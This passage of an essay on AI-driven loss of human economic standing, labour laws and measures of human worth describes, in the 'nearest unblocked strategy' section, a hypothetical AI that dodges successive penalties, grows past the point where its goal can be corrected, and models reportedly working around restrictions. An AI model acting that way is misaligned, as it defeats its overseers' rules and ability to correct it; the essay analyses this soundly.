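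This support would depend on laws, and those laws would depend on voters' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues object that taxing machines to pay everyone an income moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed money from them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay its people could fall behind one that did not.

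For this reason, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that governments tax AI use early, before they lose the incentive to help. The advice is sensible even if the danger is uncertain, since voters give up little by acting while they still have leverage. The paper overstates its case, though, by including Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

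In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks such scenarios leave out conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence makes the next one more likely, and hardly anyone organises effective opposition. Jedlička argues that people react to what they *expect* AI to do, so major resistance could begin before the machines arrive. Resistance would have its best chance then, because workers could still strike. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed, but a forecast that leaves it out probably makes the decline look too smooth.

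Voters in established democracies have the best prospects. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Laine notes in an earlier essay that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, so most people may lack this protection.

### Owning the machines

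People could also live on income from shares in the companies that own the machines. That income would depend on property law instead of a government's yearly decision about benefits. Shareholders have some bargaining power because they can sell their shares or vote against the managers. Of all the proposed supports, ownership comes closest to replacing the income and bargaining power people lose when nobody needs their work.

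But most people own too little to live on the returns. Even Norway's fund, at $300,000 per person, would pay each Norwegian only about $9,000 a year at an illustrative return of 3%. Returns might be much higher in an economy full of productive machines, but people would need to own shares before the gains arrived. Those who already had capital would benefit most, and the rest could no longer build it up by saving from their wages.

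Property rights also need a state to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have seized property before and might be more tempted to do so if the owners had no other influence. A state-owned fund such as Norway's gives individuals even less independence, because politicians decide how to spend the money.

### When support becomes cheap

Machines could make support so cheap that hardly anyone would object to paying for it. Suppose it takes 40% of a country's output to give everyone a decent life. If output grew tenfold and the cost stayed the same, that support would take only 4%. A government that cared only slightly about its people might then provide for them, or a few rich donors might.

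This support would depend mostly on affection, in the broad sense of goodwill towards strangers. It could last even if the recipients had no bargaining power, because the people paying for it would give up so little. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but they distrust any arrangement that leaves people without power. Low cost does not guarantee generosity. Equatorial Guinea's rulers, for example, could have afforded far better health care than they provided.

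The cost of looking after people might also rise. Food and housing need land and energy, which AI companies would also want for data centres and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues think these basic goods could become unaffordable even while entertainment became abundant.

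## Can rules that protect people's place in work be made to hold?

Voters who still have leverage could use it to pass laws that keep people in work, or at least require human involvement in decisions that machines could make alone. The last step of the five-step argument is that institutions will work around such laws. AI researchers have described a similar problem, in which programmers forbid a harmful action and the machine finds a slightly different one. Their account of when this happens helps explain why some labour laws hold better than others.

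### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a rule forbids an option, the *nearest unblocked strategy* is the most similar option that the rule's wording still allows. The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, explains the term with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy.

At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a large penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the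 AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. But it keeps getting more capable until nobody can change its goal against its will, and then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

In symbols, the AI in round i maximises a score Uᵢ and settles on an action Xᵢ that the programmers dislike. They subtract a penalty Pᵢ, so that

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

After an action is penalised, the AI's new choice looks acceptable until the AI discovers more options. It then switches to an action that differs from the penalised one just enough to avoid the penalty, because actions close to the penalised one usually score well for the same reasons it did.

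Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem.

1. *The AI searches for results.* If heroin scores well because of its effect on the brain, anything else with that effect will also score well.
2. *The domain is too rich to list.* In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it. Nobody can check every chemical, or every way of getting one into a person.
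3. *Nobody can state the value exactly.* Chess is also too rich to list, but a chess program needs no endless patches, because its programmers can define checkmate.

### Eurisko and two replies

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of battle, in ships that carried fuel. One option Eurisko generated was to use warships for this. A ship damaged at the front could then swap places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules had always allowed such swaps, but other players had made them only in desperation.

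The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. Lenat wrote that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

Lenat guided the program closely and thought he deserved somewhat more of the credit than it did, so the case shows what a person and a program can find together. It is still a real example of a patch that led to another loophole. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most of the cases it found, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

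Paul Christiano agrees with most of the argument but thinks it counts against only one kind of AI design. In a comment on the article, he says people are unlikely to build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of bad solutions, because such a design "looks totally doomed" for many other reasons too. He thinks people who want something they can't define should build a system that doesn't maximise a definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the article, replied that the alternatives Christiano favours, which choose actions a person would approve of, would probably end up searching for the highest score as well, and the two did not settle the question.

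The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI could learn from the patches people make to its rules. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. After a few such rules, a well-designed robot should infer that the owner doesn't want it to break any vases. Armstrong hoped that, with enough examples, an AI could also infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. He also saw a danger that the AI would learn to manipulate the person who writes the rules.

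### Firms as the optimisers

Arbital admits that people who obey the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. Even so, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people who expect no trouble for obeying only the letter of the law often switch to a practice that barely complies. Firms largely meet the three preconditions: they search for profit, they can organise work in countless ways, and no statute defines exactly what a person's place in work is worth. Christiano's reply is less useful to lawmakers than to programmers, because lawmakers have to regulate firms that already exist and pursue profit.

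Suppose a warehouse company can choose among four ways of deciding whom to dismiss. The figures are invented.

| How the company decides | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Software decides alone | $100,000 |
| Software decides and a manager signs | $95,000 |
| A manager investigates each case, with the software's help | $40,000 |
| A manager decides without software | $0 |

A law against dismissing people solely by software would cost this company $5,000 a year for the manager's signatures, and the workers would gain almost nothing. A law that required a real investigation would cost the company $60,000 if it obeyed, but it could save $55,000 by having the manager sign without investigating. If inspectors caught such companies 5% of the time, the fine would have to exceed $1.1 million to make this unprofitable.

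From outside, the company looks the same under both laws, because a manager signs every dismissal. Under the first law it is *evading* the rule by doing something that the wording allows but the purpose does not. Under the second it is breaking the rule, and the problem is weak enforcement. Compliance can also be low because the rule never covered the firm. Clearer wording would help with evasion, more inspectors would help with weak enforcement, and a gap in coverage needs a broader law.

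### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. According to the National Law Review, employers answer with a checkbox, and those who mark it must name the technology. The requirement helps the public find out when machines replace people, but it doesn't protect the jobs.

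In the first year or so, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that no employer gave AI as the reason. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that none had done so by December 2026. If only one in twenty of these workers had lost a job to automation, employers should have marked the box for about 1,400 people.

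Employers are much more willing to mention AI outside layoff notices. Giella cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that American employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total. That number may be too high, since a company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating than that its sales are weak. A company gains nothing by saying the same on a layoff notice, and may attract the state's attention. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI's role as an obstacle before the question appeared on the form.

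Many of the empty boxes may still be accurate. When the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, surveyed local businesses, very few reported laying anyone off because of AI, though some had cut back on hiring. This matches the national count of missing white-collar jobs, most of which employers seem to have left unfilled. An employer who doesn't replace people when they leave has nothing to report on a layoff notice, so slower hiring is probably the closest legal alternative to a reportable layoff.

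The rule also doesn't cover small layoffs. A mass layoff means at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 employees whatever their share (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). In July 2026 a nurses' union said that a Bronx hospital had replaced 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). A layoff of 12 people would not require a notice on its own, even if everyone agreed about the cause.

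The notices alone can't show how much of the silence comes from false reporting, honest reporting or lack of coverage. State officials could find out by sampling layoffs and comparing the notices with the companies' internal plans.

Other states have copied the idea with different wording. California's Senate Bill 951 takes effect in July 2027. It applies only when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This gives employers more discretion than New York's question, which is only whether automation contributed. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that the law doesn't change the size thresholds or penalties.

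New York's legislature has since tried a broader rule, the AI Labor Information Act. It would make private employers report how AI is affecting the workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), published in August to urge the governor to sign it. These reports could reveal unfilled posts if the state asks employers about them.

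### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check some hiring software for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The law is meant to give applicants fair treatment and the information they need to avoid biased employers. It exempts employers who keep people in charge of hiring decisions, but it doesn't require them to do so.

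The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on a score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's decision. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures. Employers can easily find a lawful way to avoid these duties. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that they can properly say the law doesn't apply to them if they make sure human managers have the predominant role.

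*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how well the law was working. In late 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

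Only 11 employers had published both. But if no audit was found, the employer may not have used such software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided the law didn't cover its software, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. The study calls this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or doesn't have to follow it. Of 26 employers who replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in the city.

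The published audits suggest that employers also choose what to reveal. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which compares the rates at which software selects different groups. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many or even most tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

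Local Law 144 doesn't forbid biased software, but employers have a reason not to publish a bad ratio, because anyone who wants to sue under other laws could use it as evidence. The penalty for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

There is also direct evidence that Local Law 144 has been weakly enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17. The city had relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and the law gives them no right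 to sue. Enforcement may get stronger, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. Better enforcement would catch employers who conceal audits, but it could do nothing about those who have lawfully given a manager the predominant role.

### Laws that require a human decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Employers can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if another law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for a human to intervene. The rule is meant to ensure that somebody can understand the person's case and change the result.

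Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, the nearest lawful alternative is to have a manager sign them, as in the warehouse example. European regulators anticipated this. They warned companies not to fabricate human involvement and said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its app had not been much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, partly because companies could otherwise get around the rule.

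These rulings show that courts can refuse to accept a signature as proof of review, but not how often employers comply. Nobody seems to have counted compliance with this rule, as was done for Local Law 144, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a reviewer thought about a case. The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a poor guide, because a low share could mean either that they approve everything or that the software is good. An inspector could learn more by mixing some deliberately wrong decisions in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

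The legal and technology scholar Ben Green doubts that most reviewers would do well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and compared the role they gave people with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggests that people often defer to bad advice from software and override good advice, and can't reliably judge which is which. Green's stronger complaint is that these policies make matters worse, because they make a flawed system seem safe to the public and shift blame from the officials and companies who chose it to the clerk who signs off on its decisions. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed human oversight works, before it uses either.

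Green's argument is about governments, which have a duty to justify themselves in a way that private employers don't. It also doesn't show that human review is always useless. A reviewer with enough time, independent evidence and no penalty for disagreeing might do much better than the people in those studies.

California has tried to require some of this through Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. No other American state had such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files (Bot Mutiny, *California signs No Robo Bosses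 Act limiting AI firings*, 2026). The employee must also receive written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this with a dispute at Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. The article warns that under the new law a person may only check a machine's conclusion against the machine's own numbers. The requirement for other information should help, unless the manager's evaluation was also based on those numbers. An employer could also avoid the requirement by arguing that the score was only one of several factors, as employers do under Local Law 144.

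### Human authorship in copyright

American copyright law protects only works that a human created. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed this in the case of Stephen Thaler, who had named a machine as the sole author of a picture. The rule exists to encourage people to create, and it also gives companies a reason to keep paying them. A publisher that replaces its illustrators with an image generator can still sell the pictures but can't stop competitors from copying them.

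The nearest lawful alternative is to have a person add something. In 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that Kris Kashtanova owned the words of a comic book and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the AI-made pictures themselves. It later registered an image that someone had assembled and repeatedly altered with AI, again for the selection and arrangement. But it refused to register a picture whose maker had entered more than 600 prompts, because in its view prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result. A company may therefore need only one person to arrange pictures that several illustrators would once have drawn, although its rights will be narrower.

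Applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated material. By early 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that included some, so many applicants do comply. Nobody knows how many others conceal it, because no test reliably identifies AI-generated work. The Office learned from social media posts how Kashtanova had made the pictures.

Unlike a label for human-made goods, this rule can hurt a company even if its customers don't care who made a product. But it matters only where exclusive rights are valuable. A company that needs a translated manual or an advertisement for next week loses little if others may copy it, so the rule gives the least protection to the freelance translators and copywriters who are already losing work.

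### Chinese rulings on dismissals because of AI

*Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (Hangzhou government, 2026) describes a worker, whom the courts call Zhou, whose job at a Hangzhou technology company was taken over by large language models. The company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs, and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more and won. The company went to court and lost, then lost again on appeal.

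Chinese employers can dismiss someone only for a reason listed in law. One is a major change in circumstances that makes it impossible to continue the contract, and the company argued that AI had caused such a change. The appeal court disagreed. In a passage quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), it found no "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties" and nothing that made the contract impossible to continue. The court said in a separate statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that companies can't dismiss people or cut their pay unilaterally because of technological progress. BestHub's *Chinese Court Rules AI‑Driven Job Replacement Cannot Justify Dismissal* describes a similar result in Beijing.

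The company had tried to get around the law by calling the dismissal a restructuring, but the court looked at the real reason for it. Zhou was also much better placed to enforce the law than a job applicant in New York City, because people notice when they lose their jobs, and Zhou could take the company to arbitration.

The ruling made replacing Zhou expensive but did not prevent it. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had to pay Zhou just over 260,000 yuan (roughly $38,000) in compensation. That is about 17 months of the reduced salary, so a company that expected a machine to do the job for five years might be willing to pay it. It could also wait for people to resign and not fill their posts. The rulings cover only companies whose workers complained, so they don't show how many others dismiss people for the same reason and settle quietly.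 Chinese courts also don't generally have to follow one another's decisions.

### When rules hold

Courts can make evasion harder by judging a practice by the purpose of the rule, as they did with SCHUFA and in Hangzhou. This resembles Armstrong's proposal. When a law lists "cars, lorries and other vehicles", a judge works out what the examples have in common and decides whether an electric scooter belongs with them. But companies can't always predict how a court will rule, which may deter them from harmless uses of AI too. Judges also need a reasonably clear purpose. A law that requires a human reviewer might be meant to prevent mistakes, to treat people with respect or to preserve the reviewer's job. If the software makes fewer mistakes without a reviewer, these purposes conflict, and the judge has to choose.

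Lawmakers can also list what they permit instead of what they forbid, as Arbital recommends for AI. British drug law shows the difference in a case much like the example of the AI and the heroin. For years the government banned recreational drugs one by one or in chemical families, and manufacturers sold slightly altered versions as "legal highs". In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of anything psychoactive, apart from a list of exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. A government review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly, although some of the trade had moved to street dealers. Manufacturers could no longer avoid the ban by altering a drug, so the remaining trade was illegal and a matter for the police.

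Employment law varies in the same way. A Chinese employer needs a permitted reason to dismiss someone, while most American employers can use any reason the law doesn't forbid, so American lawmakers have to forbid reasons one at a time. A list of permitted reasons protects workers better against methods nobody has thought of yet. But it may also make employers more reluctant to hire, and it blocks useful changes until someone approves them.

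Rules hold most easily when there are few ways to do the thing they govern and anyone can see which one a company has chosen. One of California's new laws bars lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Compliance will be hard to check, because a brief that a lawyer wrote looks much like one that AI drafted and a lawyer lightly edited. By contrast, New Jersey has required attendants to pump petrol since 1949. A driver can tell at once whether a station is obeying, and a station can't open without an attendant. The law has preserved those jobs for more than seventy years, even though drivers in almost every other state now fill their own tanks. But it covers only fuel, and drivers charge electric cars themselves, so the jobs could disappear as people stop buying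 petrol, even if every station obeys the law.

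## Would a better measure of human worth avoid the failure?

A law that keeps attendants at petrol pumps doesn't change how society measures people's worth. If people lose standing because their society judges them by output, a more direct remedy is to judge them by something else. The most developed proposals come from people who want governments to measure more than GDP.

### Thirty-one indicators instead of one

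In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to propose measures that would complement GDP. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), lists 31 indicators and aims to value people's well-being "regardless of their economic output". Some indicators are objective, such as healthy life expectancy, homicides and air pollution. Others come from surveys on whether people are satisfied with life, felt lonely for much of the previous day or trust most other people. One is the share of time people spend on unpaid domestic and care work, which GDP leaves out.

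These indicators measure how people are doing, which largely avoids the problem of substitution. A machine can produce accurate pages without a translator, but it can't raise healthy life expectancy unless people live longer in good health.

The 31 indicators still leave things out. The expert group says that some violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, can't be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and it wants legal safeguards and qualitative monitoring as well. It also left out the quality of government decision-making, because it wanted to measure results and not their causes. No indicator records whether citizens can vote a government out or strike effectively. A government could score well on all 31 while its people lost the bargaining power that had made it look after them.

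Some of the indicators would also be easy to game. A ministry could lower the share of young people not in education, employment or training by enrolling them in courses that teach nothing. A companion chatbot might reduce the share of people who say they felt lonely yesterday, though it is debatable whether that would be gaming or a real improvement. The figure for unpaid care measures only time, so a fall could mean that parents have less drudgery or that children get less attention.

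### Whether to have a headline number

The expert group could not agree on a single number to set beside GDP. Any such number has to weight its components, and the weights can decide which country ranks higher. Suppose one country scores 80 for health and 40 for income, while another scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the first country leads by 60 to 57.5. If income counts double, the second leads by 60 to 53. A statistician who wanted a particular country to do well could choose weights that favor it without falsifying anything.

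Averages can also hide a serious weakness in one area behind a strength in another. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* raises this problem but still argues for an overall index, using a method that limits how far a high score can make up for a low one.

Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the expert group's proposal and found commentators divided too. Several thought policymakers would keep relying on GDP unless they had an equally clear alternative. Others thought squeezing well-being into one figure would defeat the purpose. Both groups have a point, because a single number is easy to use for the same reason that it is easy to maximise. With 31 indicators and no weights, nobody can say exactly what would count as the maximum, which gives some protection against Goodhart's law but little help to a finance minister choosing between a hospital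 and a railway.

Governments have not agreed whether to use a single index, a few headline numbers or none. According to the United Nations (2026), a paper circulated in September after more than 160 submissions recorded support for all three options. In November, Spain and Malaysia restarted talks that should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. The September paper suggests that the new measures could eventually help guide development finance. That would give governments a reason to take the measures seriously, but also a reason to manipulate them, as with Chicago's vote counts.

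### The Human Utility Factor

A proposal from July 2026 does offer a single number, and it is meant for regulating automation. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies three components,

HUF = A × W × E.

*Agency*, A, depends on how many people have jobs, whether they earn a living wage and how much of the time that automation saves goes to things people value. *Wellbeing*, W, depends on time for family and rest. *Economic stability*, E, depends on employment and on income per person, adjusted for inequality. Kandasamy multiplies the components so that a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero.

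Let h be the number of hours in a 40-hour working week that machines take over, and let α and β be the shares of those hours that go to family and rest. Kandasamy assumes that a full-time worker starts with 7 hours a week for family and 8 for rest, not counting weekends. With the paper's standard values,

W = √((7 + αh)/7 × (8 + βh)/8).

The table applies the paper's formulas to the paper's most generous case, in which all the saved time goes to family and rest. The table splits that time equally between the two, and employment is assumed to stay at 95%.

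| Hours automated | Wage, compared with the start | A | W | E | HUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 72% | 0.81 | 2.34 | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| 29 | 59% | 0.66 | 2.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 40 | 43% | 0.48 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 1.77 |

The score peaks at about 29 hours, the same optimum Kandasamy reports for this case. But the paper sets the living wage at 85% of the starting wage, and at the peak workers earn only 59%. Multiplying the components prevents any one of them from collapsing completely, but a gain in free time can still make up for a large loss of pay. Other income might replace the lost wages, but the formula for agency does not measure whether it does.

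Kandasamy found the same weakness by simulation. Software agents representing government, industry and the population learned by trial and error to raise the score in an economy modelled on the United States. They automated 30 to 40 hours of the working week and reached scores of about 1.4 to 1.7, well above the 0.9 that Kandasamy's equations gave as the best available in that economy. Wellbeing roughly doubled while wages fell below the living wage. Kandasamy concludes that regulators should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. That is sensible advice, but a score that needs this separate safeguard can't safely serve as the goal.

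Governments could also inflate one of the inputs. Kandasamy proposes to estimate α and β partly from public spending on employment programmes, which is a loose proxy for whether a worker gets home earlier. Spending on useless training courses would raise the estimate as much as spending on good ones. The formula also omits health, safety, friendship and political influence, so a regulator who maximised it would have no reason to protect any of them.

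Even a perfect version would not help people whose government had looked after them only because it needed their work.

### Valuing what machines can't do yet

People can also respond to machines by changing what they admire. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those people consider distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs. In one experiment, half the participants read an article about advances in AI and the rest read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human.

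Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, simply telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect. These results suggest that people readily change their standards when a machine meets the old ones. However, the studies measured people's idea of human nature and did not test whether anyone would treat an unemployed person better as a result.

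If human worth is measured by what people can do and machines can't, the list of abilities that count gets shorter each time machines learn one of them, unless people think of another to add. Someone admired for writing well can lose that admiration because a company has released a new model, even though their writing is as good as ever.

The list may also shrink faster once people start to rely on it. If employers began to hire for empathy, they would want a test of empathy, and developers could then train models to pass it. The abilities that stayed on the list longest would tend to be those nobody can test, so people would find it hard to agree on who had them.

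Changing a standard is sometimes justified. Neth defends people who "move the goalposts" when a machine passes a test of intelligence. Chess was a proxy for general intelligence, and when a program played it brilliantly but could do nothing else, people learned that the proxy was poor. This is a good reason to revise a test used to find out about machines, but it does not help a person who was relying on the old test for respect.

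A list based on machines' current limits could also affect how people see one another. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people who dealt with emotionally skilled robots or assistants came to see the machines as more human. They also tended to see other people as less human and became more likely to mistreat them. If a society bases respect on emotional warmth because machines lack it, machines that appear warm could weaken that respect.

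### Chess and the "relational sector"

People still follow human chess tournaments, although IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The audience wants to see what a particular person can do under pressure, which has never required the best possible moves.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects something similar across much of the economy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined the *relational sector* as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Machines could make most other things cheap, but they can't make more human attention. As people grew richer, they would spend a larger share of their income on relational goods and services, and employment would shift to that sector.

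Suppose a household earning $50,000 spends 10% of it, $5,000, on such services. If its income doubled and the share rose to 30%, it would spend $30,000, or six times as much. That could pay for many new jobs, provided ordinary households received the extra income.

Imas gives Starbucks as an example. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in its cafés, and the company was hiring more baristas per shop and cutting back automation. This is one company's account of several changes made at once, and at least one of them, better seating, doesn't involve human attention.

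Experiments provide better evidence that origin matters. In *Defending humankind*, four experiments with 1,708 people, participants liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when they believed AI had made it. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* reports that participants felt more emotion when they thought the artist was human, with an average rating of 4.09 against 3.17. This is a fairly modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

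These experiments measured what people liked and felt, which is weak evidence of what they would pay. Someone may prefer a human illustrator's picture in a survey and still buy a machine-made one if it costs a hundredth as much. The preference may also fade. *Defending humankind* found it was stronger among people who believed only humans can be creative, and fewer people may believe that after growing up with machines that paint.

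### Faked origins and limited demand

In the art experiments, participants' responses to the same picture also depended on what the researchers told them about its origin, so a seller who passes off a machine's picture as a person's can expect the same benefit. A false label costs almost nothing, and the more buyers will pay for human work, the more a seller gains by lying. Recruiters could not tell which cover letters involved ChatGPT, and most buyers of pictures or novels will probably do no better.

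Buyers may lose trust when they find out a seller lied. *The illusion of empathy* describes how AI can imitate sincerity convincingly, but notes that people's belief in it can quickly collapse. If enough sellers lied, buyers might stop paying extra for anything labeled human-made, and honest artists would lose too.

It is easiest to prove that a person made something when the customer is present. Chess organisers search players for electronic devices and delay some broadcasts to stop anyone passing on a computer's advice. Readers can't watch a novelist write the way customers can watch a barista make coffee. Even in a café, the company could have a machine make the coffee and pay a person only to write on the cup.

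Demand for human work may also be too small to employ everyone. A reader of Imas's essay objected that the owners of the machines would be few and would have limited time to enjoy other people's services. In an extreme case, if 1% of people owned all the machines and everyone else worked 40 hours a week serving them in person, each owner would receive 3,960 hours of service a week. To use all of it in about 112 waking hours, each owner would need about 35 people in attendance at every waking moment.

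The people who served the owners could also buy haircuts and music lessons from one another, which would create more work. But they would still have to buy food and energy from the owners, which would return much of their income to the people who already had the most. The relational sector could employ far more people if everyone had a share of the machines' output.

### Being valued for one's company

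A society that valued people for their relationships could be as unequal as one that valued them for output. Clara Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* looks for precedents among groups whose status did not come from work. At the court of Louis XIV, nobles spent their days on gossip, rank and the king's favour. In an American city in the 1980s, wealthy women who had never expected to take jobs sat on charity boards, partly to preserve their social circle. About a third disliked the work, and one said it was "that illusion of being useful that's satisfying".

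Collier's third case is a working-class Italian-American district of Boston in the late 1950s. The men had jobs but cared little about them, and life revolved around relatives and childhood friends. The community was warm to those who fitted in, but residents distrusted outsiders, and a boy who did too well at school or wanted an office job might be bullied for it. Collier thinks all three groups had so much gossip and conformity because a person's dignity came from belonging, so anyone's behaviour could embarrass the whole group.

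Three chosen cases can't show that every such society would turn out this way. Two were wealthy elites guarding inherited privilege, and the third was poor and had good reasons to distrust officials. But the cases do show an advantage of judging people by output. A translation agency that counts accurate pages doesn't need to consider whether the translator is charming or comes from the right family. A shy or unpopular person can earn a living that way, but might struggle in an economy that mainly rewarded being good company.

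In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns considers a similar fear through "Nosedive", a television drama in which everyone competes for a single popularity score. The paper points out that valuing human presence need not produce one ranking for everybody. A person could be a poor dinner guest and a much-loved football coach. This is a safeguard, but it would weaken if an app combined people's ratings into one number. That number would be a new proxy, and people would learn to be pleasant in whatever way raised it.

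### Changing the measure or stopping in time

Every replacement so far could fail if people pursued it hard enough. Neth therefore considers two remedies that do not depend on finding the right measure at the start.

One way to avoid the failure is to change the proxy as it fails. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's exact version, the proxy always consists of two features: the one where extra resources currently do the most good and the one where they do the least. In their website example, the designers would trade some variety for revenue only until both were equally worth improving, and would then choose another pair. Under the Compactness condition, and if nothing else changes during each trade, this process leads to the best feasible state.

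Neth objects that it requires someone to be able to measure every feature, know how much each one currently adds to true utility, and hold the others steady. Anyone who could do all that would hardly need a proxy. The difficulty is greater for human worth because people disagree about what the features are.

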